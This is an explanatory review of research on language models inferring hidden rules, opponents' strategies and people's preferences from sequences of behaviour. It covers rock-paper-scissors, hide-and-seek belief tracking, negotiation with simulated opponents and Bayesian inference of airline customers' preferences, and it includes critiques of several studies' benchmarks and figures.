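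The Viterbi algorithm, which Dai and colleagues use as their reference, is not quite the theoretical optimum they call it. It finds the single most likely sequence of hidden states and forecasts from the last one. After one rock from the moody player, it would select the bold mood and forecast another rock at 74%, when the correct figure is 64%. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, used the exact calculation with 12 open models of up to 8 billion weights. The models' forecasts again generally approached the optimum, so the main result does not depend on the flawed reference.

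The first study also used records of real animals. Seven mice saw an image on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to choose a side. With more than 1,000 earlier trials in the prompt, the language model predicted their choices 86.2% of the time, compared with 82.2% for a hidden Markov model that neuroscientists designed for this task. It did much worse on rats that saw no image and had to learn which side was currently more rewarding. A longer record barely improved its predictions, which remained far less accurate than a specialised model's. The rats' behaviour was changing as they learned, so earlier trials may have been a poor guide to later ones.

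### How a model can forecast without finding the rule

A predictor could forecast Ben's moves from similar past cases, just as it could with loan decisions. If the machine has just played rock, the predictor would look up what Ben did the other times the machine played rock. Statisticians call this an n-gram predictor because it uses short runs of n symbols. Such records can be useful even for complicated targets. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reduces the logs of AI agents to compact diagrams of which step directly follows which, and uses them to predict the agents' next steps within milliseconds.

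In their follow-up, Dai and colleagues found that no known method matched the language models' forecasts in every setting. The closest were two kinds of n-gram predictor and a "spectral" method, which works from the frequencies of short runs of symbols. Baum–Welch, which explicitly estimates the probabilities behind the data, improved differently from the language models as the sequences grew, so the researchers ruled it out.

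The researchers then changed a small part of Qwen-3-1.7B's internal state to what it would have been after a different sequence, and checked whether the model's forecast changed to match. Changes based on an n-gram predictor with a window of four symbols had the most consistent effect among the learning methods they compared. They conclude that language models use approximations based on a limited window, even when a longer memory would give better forecasts.

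This evidence about the mechanism comes mainly from one small model, and it is compatible with the model having an estimate of the hidden state. The researchers could read such an estimate from Qwen's internal state, and changing it changed the forecasts. They could read the estimate just as well in OLMo-2-1B, but changing it had no effect, so that model was apparently not using it.

### Naming the player

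*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name two players' strategies from a record of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds of rock, paper, scissors. The prompt described 19 possible strategies. Sixteen choose each move with fixed probabilities, such as rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. The other three respond to the opponent's last move by copying it, beating it or losing to it. The models only watched, as in *Observer, Not Player* (Wang and Liu, 2025), an earlier demonstration with a similar set of players. If the models had played, their win rates would have reflected planning and luck as well as how well they understood their opponent.

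The study tested seven model configurations: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both with reasoning (DeepSeek Reasoner) and without it (DeepSeek Chat). All seven were worse at naming the history-dependent players than the other players. The gap was statistically significant for every configuration except GPT-5, where chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

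Longer records did not help. All seven configurations got worse at naming players with fixed probabilities as the record grew from 100 to 1,000 rounds, and nearly all got worse at naming the history-dependent ones. For four of them, Wang and colleagues report how many of the history-dependent players each model identified:

| Model | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
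| GPT-5 | 92% | 84% | 70% | 80% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 82% | 88% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58% | 52% | 34% | 40% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 42% | 48% | 44% | 14% |

Each figure comes from at most 100 games, so differences of about ten points could be due to chance. DeepSeek Reasoner may not have done worse on these players, but DeepSeek Chat clearly did. The results probably understate what the strongest current systems can do, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash is the smaller of two models in its family and both GPT-5 models ran at a low reasoning setting.

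The researchers also tried a maximum-likelihood method, which picks the candidate that makes the record most probable. It named every player correctly at every record length. Perfect accuracy at 100 rounds is implausible if the players drew their moves at random. About one time in five, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors 50%, 25% and 25% of the time will produce a 100-round record that better fits one of two neighbouring candidates (50%, 33% and 17%, or 50%, 17% and 33%). Either the records matched the stated percentages more closely than chance would allow, or the score is wrong.

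At 1,000 rounds such a mix-up would almost never happen, so a perfect score is believable. The language models therefore did worse as the evidence got stronger.

The layout of the record also affected the scores, but not always in the same direction. Putting the 100-round record in a table raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 72% to 98% on players with fixed probabilities, but lowered it from 58% to 29% on history-dependent players. The low scores are therefore partly due to how the models process a long list.

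### The right frequencies from the wrong rule

In a second experiment, four of the configurations read 1,000 rounds between a history-dependent player and one with fixed probabilities. They named both players and then wrote the next 1,000 rounds. In this free-running simulation, each move has to follow from moves the model has just generated. Wang and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which the models saw the true history and predicted only the next move.

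| Model | Named both players correctly | Next move correct, given the true history | Next move correct when it had named the player correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 78% | 93.3% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26% | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 18% | 52.5% | 66.7% |

Guessing would get the next move right about 33% of the time. DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5-mini did better than chance but often failed to apply a one-step rule even once, including when they had already named it. The other two models could usually apply the rule once, so the errors in their simulations came partly from failing to keep applying it.

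In the stronger models, however, the share of simulations that had followed the rule perfectly so far dropped a little early on and then levelled off. For some models, it stayed at or above the share of players they had named correctly. If DeepSeek Reasoner's errors had been independent, at a rate of 2.8%, only 6% of its simulations would have reached 100 rounds without one. It seems that a model usually either had the rule from the start and kept to it, or never had it. Mistakes also mattered less here than in the running totals that Sinha and colleagues asked for, because the scoring checked each move against the history the model had actually written.

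The prompt may have caused some of the failures, because it told the models to avoid repeating short patterns. That instruction is sensible for imitating a random player, but it can conflict with a rule. For example, a player who copies an opponent that always plays rock will also play rock every time. The prompt did allow long runs of one move if the strategy strongly implied them.

Checking only how often each move occurred would have missed many of the failures. Among 282 strategies that the models got wrong, 41.8% were within 0.02 of the right frequencies, and 62.1% were within 0.10. (A distance of 0.02 means that changing two moves in every hundred would make the frequencies equal.) This matters for people who use language models to simulate customers or voters, because the totals can look right even when the simulated people respond to events in the wrong way.

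### Rules with a longer memory

DeepSeek Reasoner also attempted harder rules. It did well when a rule depended on both players' last moves instead of just the opponent's. When the rule depended on the last two rounds, it could still usually name the player, but it less often followed the rule perfectly.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the game with sequences of As, Bs and Cs. They gave the models 256 or 2,048 letters of a sequence to continue. Each letter's probability depended on the one, two, four or eight letters before it. In half of the tests, the prompt also included the rule and its probabilities.

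One measure was the gain in log probability of the model's letters under the true rule compared with the overall letter frequencies. If three letters are equally common and the model writes one that the rule makes 80% likely, the gain is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.33), or about 0.9. If the rule makes the letter 10% likely, the gain is about −1.2. The average gain was often positive for orders one to four, but at order eight it dropped sharply for most models and became negative in several cases. Giving the model a longer sequence or stating the rule explicitly did not reliably fix this.

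The researchers argue that the sequence still contained enough information, because a simple counting program did better than the models at order eight. But such a rule needs a separate set of probabilities for every possible run of preceding letters, and the number of runs grows very quickly with the order.

| Order of the rule | Possible runs of preceding letters | Average appearances of each in 2,048 letters |
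|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 682 |
| 2 | 9 | 227 |
| 4 | 81 | 25 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.3 |

Nobody could have worked out the full order-eight rule from the sequence unless it kept returning to the same few runs. The counting program used shorter runs whenever it had not seen the full one, and Wang and colleagues accept that it did not recover the whole rule. Its success shows that the models used the available evidence poorly, but it does not show that they missed a rule that could be worked out from that evidence.

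Stating the rule does not make the task easy either. A complete order-eight table has 6,561 rows, and for every letter it writes, the model has to find the right row and then choose a letter at random with the right probabilities. Language models are bad at this kind of random choice. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when each random number came from a separate request. The models did better when they wrote many numbers in one answer, as in the letter task, because they could see what they had already written.

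### Why models can forecast well and still fail to name the rule

Dai and colleagues required less of the model than Wang and colleagues did. They read the probability of each possible next symbol directly from the model, so it did not have to count in writing, name a strategy or draw a random move. A model can also predict the next move correctly while misidentifying the strategy. If it confuses a 50%, 25%, 25% player with a 50%, 33%, 17% player, it will still predict rock, the 50% move, and be right just as often.

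This may also explain why longer records helped in one study and not in the other. An extra round can help a forecast by adding another case similar to the present one. But when a model checks a rule in writing, an extra round is also another chance to misread, and one misreading can look like proof that Ben is not copying. If a model misreads one round in a thousand, it will find at least one false exception in 10% of 100-round records and 63% of 1,000-round records. Neither group tested this explanation, which assumes that the models rejected a rule over a single exception instead of allowing for the occasional error.

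The two studies also used different models and sequences, which limits the comparison. The table of next-move predictions is better evidence that forecasting and naming abilities can differ, because the same models did both tasks on the same kind of game. However, a model had to name both players to get credit but predict only one of them.

### Letting the model run code

Wang and colleagues do not describe giving the models any way to run code, and the prompt for the letter task forbade code in the answer. The maximum-likelihood method is a short program, and a model that could write and run it would probably identify nearly every player from 1,000 rounds, since the prompt already listed the candidates.

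Without such a list, the model would also have to think of the right rule. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, studied this with an agent based on GPT-4o that proposed descriptions of its opponent's strategy in words. A formula scored each description by how well it predicted the opponent's next moves. The agent won often against most opponents with one-step rules but did no better than chance against the most complex opponent. The 218 people who had played the same opponents for 300 rounds each had similar results. When the researchers gave the agent a correct description of the strategy, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven opponents. Its main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right rule, whereas the models in Wang and colleagues' study had the right rule in the prompt and failed to pick it out.

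In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many short Python programs that might explain how an agent moved around a grid. They weighted the programs by Bayes' theorem, like the candidate rules for the loan officer, and ran the most probable ones to forecast the agent's moves. This method predicted better than asking a language model for the next action directly, both one step ahead and over about ten steps. A program that contains the right rule keeps applying it however long it runs. The method also predicted people's moves about as well as other people did, although people were better at anticipating some goals, such as gathering all the pink blocks in a corner.

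The most demanding test of this approach used industrial controllers, the computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) gave Claude a summary of 4,000 time steps of a controller's inputs and outputs and asked it to write a program that behaved the same way. They ran each program against the record and sent Claude the mismatches, up to three times. For 43 of 47 controllers, the final program reproduced the record exactly. On new inputs of the same kind, the programs agreed with the original controllers 94% of the time on average. A standard method that builds a diagram of states from the record fitted the record equally well but agreed with the controllers only 40% of the time on new inputs.

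Running the code was mainly useful as a check, since 40 of the 43 programs were right on the first attempt. Ordinary software had also helped beforehand by condensing the record and pointing out regularities such as constant delays. When Chang and Khan secretly changed the behaviour of ten controllers but kept their original names, Claude's programs agreed with the changed versions 98% of the time and with the originals 41% of the time, so Claude was not just recalling familiar programs. These records contained discriminating examples, in the sense used for the loan example, and Claude followed them.

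Most of the remaining errors came from situations missing from the record. One program, a pulse generator, matched its controller perfectly until the researchers chose inputs to trigger rare behaviour, when agreement fell to 13%. For 31 controllers whose programs had failed such tests, the researchers gave Claude one extra record of rare behaviour and asked for a new program. Average agreement on further tests of this kind rose from 80% to 98%.

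## Predicting and answering an opponent in a game

A player who works out an opponent's rule still has to choose a move. Xie, Zhao and Wilson describe a chain from history to forecast to best response to payoff. A language model can fail at one step and succeed at the others, so it is hard to tell from its game score which step went wrong.

### How a better forecast can lose

Xie, Zhao and Wilson use a version of hide-and-seek in which both players choose one of two hiding places at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite. If the hider goes left with probability q, the seeker's expected score is 2q − 1 for looking left and 1 − 2q for looking right. Looking left is therefore the best response whenever q is above one half, no matter by how much.

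Suppose the true probability of left is 55%.

| Seeker's forecast of left | Squared error | Best response to the forecast | Expected points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.16 | Left | +0.10 |
| 55% | 0 | Left | +0.10 |
| 45% | 0.01 | Right | −0.10 |

The 95% forecast is much less accurate than the 45% one but leads to the better move, so payoffs can improve while forecasts stay poor. Payoffs also depend on luck, and a seeker who always made the better move, looking left, would still end a 50-round match with a negative score about one time in five.

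### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer and colleagues found that several open models besides Llama 2 70B could predict a constant opponent without beating it. These models played rock, paper and scissors about equally often. That is the equilibrium strategy for this game because no opponent can exploit it, but it also can't take advantage of a predictable opponent. Against constant rock it averages zero points a round, while paper earns one.

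The researchers use two terms for the abilities that came apart here. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, and they measure it by the share of moves a model predicts correctly. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to their behaviour. The measure for this is regret:

regret = the sum, over all rounds, of (reward under the best policy against this partner − reward the player received)

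They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best response to the model's forecasts. Comparing this with the model's actual regret shows how much the model loses by not acting on its forecasts. For Llama 2 70B, this loss accounted for nearly the whole shortfall.

One possible explanation is that the models forecast in one prompt and played in another, so they did not have the forecast when they chose a move. To test this, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what the opponent was about to play. The model still fell short by 0.24 points a round. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs or the opponent fell short by only 0.08.

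Telling Llama 3 to maximise its reward reduced the shortfall to 0.15, and then removing the payoff table from the prompt reduced it to 0.10. Removing the record of earlier rounds instead of the table raised it to 1.28, worse than random play. This suggests that Llama 3 mostly repeated moves that had scored well before and was poor at working out a reply from the rules.

A model can also play well while predicting poorly. Against opponents that always made the same move, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a small reasoning model, fell short by only 0.07 points a round. But it predicted their moves correctly 64% of the time, and following its predictions would have lost it 0.54 points a round. A player can learn by trial and error that paper keeps winning without ever predicting that the opponent will play rock.

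That approach works less well when the opponent reacts. Against tit-for-tat opponents, whose moves depend on the player's last one, the same model did little better than random play at rock, paper, scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect, it predicted 89% of a tit-for-tat partner's moves but scored far below the simple learning program. Defecting earns more in the current round but provokes retaliation in the next, so the best response to one predicted move can be a bad policy over many rounds.

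These experiments used old or small models. They show that a model can predict an opponent well without answering it well, and the reverse, but not how often this happens in the strongest models of 2026.

### Asking for the prediction first

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, found that GPT-4 could also predict a partner without adapting to it. In their game, traditionally called the Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose football or ballet and score nothing if their choices differ. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed.

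People often settle this conflict by taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched its partner in only half the rounds. This earned it 50 points over ten rounds, whereas following the alternation would have earned 85. Changing the names of the options, their order, the units of reward or the story around the game did not change this behaviour.

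GPT-4 could nevertheless predict its partner's pattern of moves correctly from round 5 when Akata, Schulz and colleagues asked it to predict as well as play, and from round 3 when it only watched the same moves. When they then asked it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate from round 5.

In another experiment, 195 people played ten rounds of each game against GPT-4, with or without this prompt. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often and scored higher when GPT-4 predicted their move first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not change people's scores.

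GPT-4's most unfriendly behaviour in these experiments came in the prisoner's dilemma, where it never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. When told in advance that the partner would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. Against a partner certain to cooperate, defecting earns 10 points a round and cooperating earns 8, so GPT-4 was making the best response for a player who cares only about its own score, rather than failing to predict or respond to its partner.

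Some later models coordinate better. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents based on Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end of repeated Battle of the Sexes games, while agents based on Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. This coordination is weaker evidence of prediction than adapting to a programmed partner, because two agents with the same habits can match each other's choices without predicting anything.

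Prompting a model to predict its opponent's move helps in some cases and hurts in others. When Riemer and colleagues tried it with Llama 3 70B, it reduced regret in rock, paper, scissors and the prisoner's dilemma but increased it in the Battle of the Sexes. Xie, Zhao and Wilson used a longer version, in which the model names the opponent's strategy, predicts its move, states the best reply and then acts. Against their most sophisticated standard opponent, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points per 50-round match as hider, but its gain of 1.7 points as seeker could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-32B, playing seeker against an opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, scored 26.8 points a match lower with the longer version than when it simply named a move, although the two sets of matches also differed in other ways.

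Such a prompt can go wrong with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In 1,000 decisions in each role, Qwen always played the move it had called best. That move was the correct reply to its own prediction 959 times as hider but only 394 times as seeker. In both roles, Qwen seems to have tended to avoid the place it expected its opponent to choose, which is right for a hider and wrong for a seeker. GPT-5.4 made no such mistakes in a similar test of 54 decisions, so any weakness in its play must come from its predictions of the opponent's moves.

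### Opponents whose beliefs are on record

The main opponents in Xie, Zhao and Wilson's study learn as they play, and they differ in how they model the other player. An order-0 opponent estimates how often the other player chooses each place. An order-1 opponent treats the other player as an order-0 learner and works out what that learner would expect. An order-2 opponent also allows for the possibility that the other player is an order-1 learner. Because these opponents are programs, the researchers can read out each one's beliefs and the probability of each possible move before every round.

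This makes it possible to test belief tracking, following the changing estimates of an agent that is learning. Belief tracking is harder than recovering a fixed rule from a record of moves. An order-2 opponent's internal state consists of 37 numbers, and two opponents that currently expect the same move can learn different things from the next round.

Ordinary play gives little sign that the Qwen models can predict and answer an opponent. Random play scores zero on average, but over 50 rounds against the order-2 opponent, the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 lost 13.0 points as seeker and 16.1 as hider. The 3-billion-weight version lost 4.9 and 11.1. The opponent apparently found patterns in the models' moves, and the larger model was easier to exploit.

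The researchers tested three of GPT-5.4's abilities separately, using recorded ten-round matches so that its answers could not affect later rounds. The easiest was applying known rules. Given the exact update rules, GPT-5.4 made 52 of 54 forecasts correctly when it updated the opponent's state one round at a time, but only 43 when it had to work through the whole history in one answer.

In the next test, GPT-5.4 saw only the moves and payoffs, not the opponent's type or rules. Across 24 matches, its reports of the opponent's belief were typically off by about 16 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.027). Always answering 50% would have been more accurate, with a typical error of about 11 points (a mean squared error of 0.013).

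The opponents' beliefs stayed fairly close to 50% over ten rounds, so a report that moved in the right direction but too far could score worse than a constant guess. This makes GPT-5.4's worse score less serious than it sounds, but someone relying on its reports would still have done better to use the constant guess.

Reporting the belief did not clearly help GPT-5.4 forecast the opponent's next move either. The forecast error was 0.059 when it reported the belief first and 0.064 when it didn't, and the difference is well within chance. A separate predictor, trained on other matches against the same kinds of opponent, had an error of 0.019, so the history did contain useful information. But unlike GPT-5.4, that predictor had learned in training what kinds of opponent to expect. The study has no Bayesian reference for a predictor without that knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the gap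 GPT-5.4 could have closed from ten rounds of play.

In the last test, the researchers took 54 decisions from six matches and replaced GPT-5.4's estimate of the opponent's belief with the actual one. GPT-5.4 then chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and its regret fell by 0.19 points a round (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.27). Beliefs taken from other matches did not have this effect, so the improvement depended on the content of the belief and not merely on having a number in the prompt.

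These results suggest that GPT-5.4 is better at using information about an opponent than at inferring it, although six matches is a small sample. The supplied belief also left the model little to work out. If a hider expects the seeker to look left, it will probably hide on the right, so the seeker should look right. A player who knows what the hider expects needs only those two steps and can skip the recursive learning that produced the expectation.

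### Training on the opponent's probabilities

Xie, Zhao and Wilson then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the true probability of the opponent's next move, to test whether it could learn to forecast these opponents. Each training example contained the history and a description of the opponent's type, parameter settings and starting state, but not its update rules. On 60 new matches with such descriptions, fine-tuning reduced the mean squared error from 0.081 to 0.010; always answering 50% would give 0.059.

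Most of that accuracy depended on the description. On another 60 matches, the trained model's error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it. The researchers continued training two versions of the model for the same number of updates, one with a description in every example and the other with a description in only half of them.

| Further training | Error with a description | Error from history alone |
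|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| Every example described | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Half the examples described | 0.009 | 0.034 |

Practice without descriptions therefore reduced the error of forecasts made from history alone by 32%, and it did not appear to make forecasts worse when a description was available. Forecasts of order-1 and order-2 opponents improved, but forecasts of order-0 opponents got worse. The model still did not reliably beat a constant guess for order-2 opponents.

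The opponents also had the same parameter settings throughout. A model trained on them could do well by recognising which of the three opponents it faced, much as a model can recognise a familiar task from a few examples. The experiment does not test whether the training would help with a new kind of learner.

Training Qwen on good moves improved its scores, but the evidence that it also improved Qwen's forecasting is weaker. Against the order-2 opponent, Qwen's average result rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Both later scores are close to zero, and a random player's average over 20 matches has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so Qwen may simply have become harder for that opponent to predict. It was still predictable to GPT-5.4, losing 14.7 points a match as hider against it.

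Another training run produced a model whose predicted move, stated best reply and final action agreed more than 99% of the time. It chose the right replies to its own forecasts, but those forecasts were worse than a constant guess, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078 for the guess. This is the reverse of Llama 2's problem in rock, paper, scissors.

### Extrapolating a trend or learning about the other players

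A model could also use the history of a game without modelling anyone's beliefs, by continuing whatever trend it sees. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, conclude that this is mainly what happens. In their game, 50 agents based on the same model decide whether to join a public project at an announced cost. An agent that stays out gets nothing, and one that joins gets

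payoff = its private value + β × the number of agents who join − the cost

The private values range from 0 to 49, and β is 0.25 or 0.75. Joining is worthwhile only if enough others join, so each agent has to predict what the others will do while they make the same kind of prediction.

The researchers compared turnout with the rational expectations equilibrium, in which all the agents forecast turnout correctly and respond to it in their own interest. Each cost has one equilibrium turnout, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Every session used the same six costs, but in different orders. In some orders the cost rose or fell steadily, while in others it jumped between high and low. Liu, Li and colleagues reasoned that an agent that works out the equilibrium should do equally well with every order, whereas one that extrapolates should do well only when the costs follow a trend.

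The table shows how far turnout typically was from equilibrium when β was 0.25. The "converging" order starts at the extremes and works inwards, and the "diverging" order does the reverse.

| Order of costs | GPT-5, no history | GPT-5, three rounds | Qwen3-Plus, no history | Qwen3-Plus, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 6.2 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 9.2 |
| Decreasing | 9.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
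| Converging | 15.9 | 7.3 | 16.0 | 14.7 |
| Diverging | 17.2 | 3.3 | 16.3 | 11.9 |

Their conclusion is based largely on the converging order, where GPT-5 stayed far from equilibrium even with history, especially when β was 0.75. The diverging order has no steady trend either, yet history helped GPT-5 more there than in any other row. History also helped Qwen3-Plus in the diverging order, but made it do slightly worse when costs fell steadily. Neither pattern fits the extrapolation account.

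There is a more basic problem in the columns without history. An agent that sees only the current cost cannot know the order of the costs, so its results should be about the same in every row, but GPT-5's range from 6.2 to 17.2. Something other than visible history must have differed between the sessions, and its effect was about as large as the one the experiment was meant to measure.

The choice of benchmark also matters, because ignoring history is rational only if an agent can count on everyone else to play the equilibrium, and these agents did not. With a β of 0.75 and a cost of 47.49, the equilibrium turnout is 10, but GPT-5's fitted response in a separate test without history implies a turnout of about 18. An agent with a private value of 36 would lose 3.99 by joining if 10 agents joined in total, but would gain 2.01 if 18 did. If earlier rounds suggest that turnout will be high, the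 agent should join, although the benchmark counts this as a mistake.

Liu, Li and colleagues also report that providing six rounds of history instead of three makes little difference. But the sessions lasted only six rounds, so the two conditions were identical until round 5, and the longer history contained only two extra rounds in round 6. Their experiment therefore can't distinguish trend-following from sensible learning about the other players. Programmed players with known rules, like those in the hide-and-seek study, would let researchers calculate the best response to what the others were doing.

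### Adding a simulated opponent

If a language model can describe an opponent but does not use the description well, software can connect the two steps. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for repeated negotiations. In one game, a seller whose costs are 43 bargains with a buyer who can pay up to 63, and neither knows the other's limit. Two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents played this game 20 times in a row with access to their past negotiations. For most combinations of bargaining styles, they earned about as much in the last five games as in the first five.

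The researchers' method adapts fictitious play, an old procedure in which a player counts how often the opponent has made each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. Counting does not work for free-form messages, which hardly ever repeat exactly, so a language model takes over the job:

1. One copy of the model reads the past negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part.
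2. Another copy thinks of several strategies, usually five, and writes a possible message for each.
3. The two copies play out the rest of the negotiation from each message.
4. The agent sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

The simulator is instructed to assume the outcome that favours its own side when it is unsure. This encourages the agent to try things that might work, but it also makes the simulator's predictions biased by design.

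Liu, Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the harm that an inaccurate simulator can do. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the simulator's probabilities are off by at most 0.02 at each of the opponent's five turns. The estimated value of any plan is then off by at most 0.10, the sum of the five errors. The paper says an agent that chooses the plan with the highest estimated value can also lose at most 0.10. The correct limit is twice that, 0.20, because the estimate may be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one.

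The next table compares three ways of choosing among candidate messages, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the opponent. The figures are gains over the same model without any of these methods. The paper does not define their units, so they are useful mainly for comparing the methods.

| Model and role | A model judges the messages | One answer simulates both sides | A separate model simulates the opponent |
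|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +0.7 | +0.0 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | +2.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | +4.1 | +2.6 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +18.1 | +11.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.8 | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | +10.6 | +5.3 | +14.7 |

The separate simulator did best in every row, and in 11 of 12 comparisons when a second game, about trading resources, is included. But many of the differences are within the margins of error, and the simulator's own contribution varied. When Qwen3 was the seller, writing several messages and having a model judge them produced nearly the whole gain, whereas when Qwen3 was the buyer, adding the simulator more than doubled the gain.

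There is also some direct evidence that the simulator learned about the opponent. As the record of negotiations grew, it more often picked the message that would have done best against the real opponent. Unlike a model forecasting an unfamiliar agent's decisions from a description alone, the simulator had transcripts of the same opponent.

With four candidate messages, Gemini used about 11 times as much text as it did without the method, and its gain was 12.1. With ten candidates, it used about 29 times as much, and its gain was 12.7.

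In *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify the opponent's strategy and a small trained network to choose the reply. Their game, MicroRTS, is a simple war game in which players gather resources, build units and attack. The researchers described each strategy by a few features, such as how many workers it uses and whether it is aggressive. They had 30 strategies play one another and trained the network on the results to predict which of two strategies would win. During a game, Qwen2.5-72B identified the opponent's strategy from a summary of its actions. The program then used the network to search for the strategy most likely to beat it, and Qwen turned that strategy into a plan.

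This system won 97.0% of its games against other players based on the same model. Of those players, the best one that planned without an explicit strategy won 52.3%. The paper calls this an 85% improvement, measured relative to the lower figure.

Opponent modelling accounts for only part of that difference. When the researchers let Qwen choose the reply without the network, the win rate against players with fixed strategies fell from 92.5% to 85.3%. When they kept the network but removed a set of handwritten tips for turning strategies into plans, it fell to 55.0%. They did not compare the system with a player that used the single strongest strategy against everyone, so it is unclear how many of its wins depended on recognising the opponent.

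## Inferring what a person wants from their choices

In hide-and-seek, both players know what counts as winning. But when a person picks a flight, the predictor has to infer what they wanted, and the only evidence may be which flights they chose and which they turned down.

Inverse planning works backwards from what someone did to the beliefs and desires that would explain it. Cognitive scientists developed it in the 2000s as an account of how people understand one another (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025, *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*). The calculation is the same as for the loan officer, with preferences in place of rules. The likelihood comes from a forward model, which describes how someone with given preferences chooses. In the simplest forward model, people always take the option they like best.

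### Which preferences one choice rules out

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses this forward model to simulate airline customers. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Each customer has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for every feature, and a negative weight means the customer wants less of that feature. A flight's score is the sum of each feature's value times its weight, and the customer takes the flight with the highest score. Four features with five possible weights make 625 combinations, or 624 without the customer who doesn't care about any feature.

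With only duration and price there are 24 possible customers, few enough to check by hand. Suppose one of them chooses among these invented flights:

| Flight | Duration | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

She takes flight 2, which is long and cheap. A customer with weights of −1 for both features would score it at −0.9 − 0.2 = −1.1, lower than the other two flights at −1.0 each, so she cannot be that customer. Repeating the calculation for all 24 possible customers leaves 12 who fit her choice.

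| Weight on duration | Price −1 | Price −0.5 | Price 0 | Price 0.5 | Price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wants short flights) | out | out | out | out | out |
| −0.5 | possible | out | out | out | out |
| 0 | possible | possible | (excluded) | out | out |
| 0.5 | possible | possible | possible | possible | out |
| 1 (wants long flights) | possible | possible | possible | possible | possible |

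If all 24 customers were equally likely at first, each of the remaining 12 now has a probability of one in twelve. Seven of them like low prices, and nine like long flights. Most people would guess that she was saving money because they know that hardly anyone enjoys a long flight, but the equal starting probabilities don't reflect that.

She next chooses a short flight (duration 0.1, price 0.5) over a long one that is slightly cheaper (0.8 and 0.4) and a third that is both longer and more expensive (0.5 and 0.6). Of the 12 customers, only the one with weights of −0.5 for duration and −1 for price would make that choice, so she cares a lot about price and a little about time.

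### Five rounds of flights

In the full task, a language model spent five rounds recommending one of three flights and then learning which one the customer wanted. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights without feedback. Their Bayesian reference, the Bayesian Assistant, kept a probability for each of the 624 customers and recommended flights using the average of the weights that were still possible. They also recruited 720 people to play the assistant's part for 48 of the simulated customers.

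| Predictor | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian reference | 58% | 81% |

Guessing would be right 33% of the time. Gemini improved nearly as much as people did, but Gemma did not improve at all. Giving Gemma 30 rounds, asking it to reason step by step, or writing the flights as plain numbers did not help.

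Gemma's flat score is weaker evidence than it looks that the model failed to infer the customer's preferences. When the researchers put the Bayesian reference's estimate of those preferences into the prompt, Gemma still chose the right flight only 38% of the time. Its accuracy would therefore have stayed flat even if it had inferred the preferences correctly.

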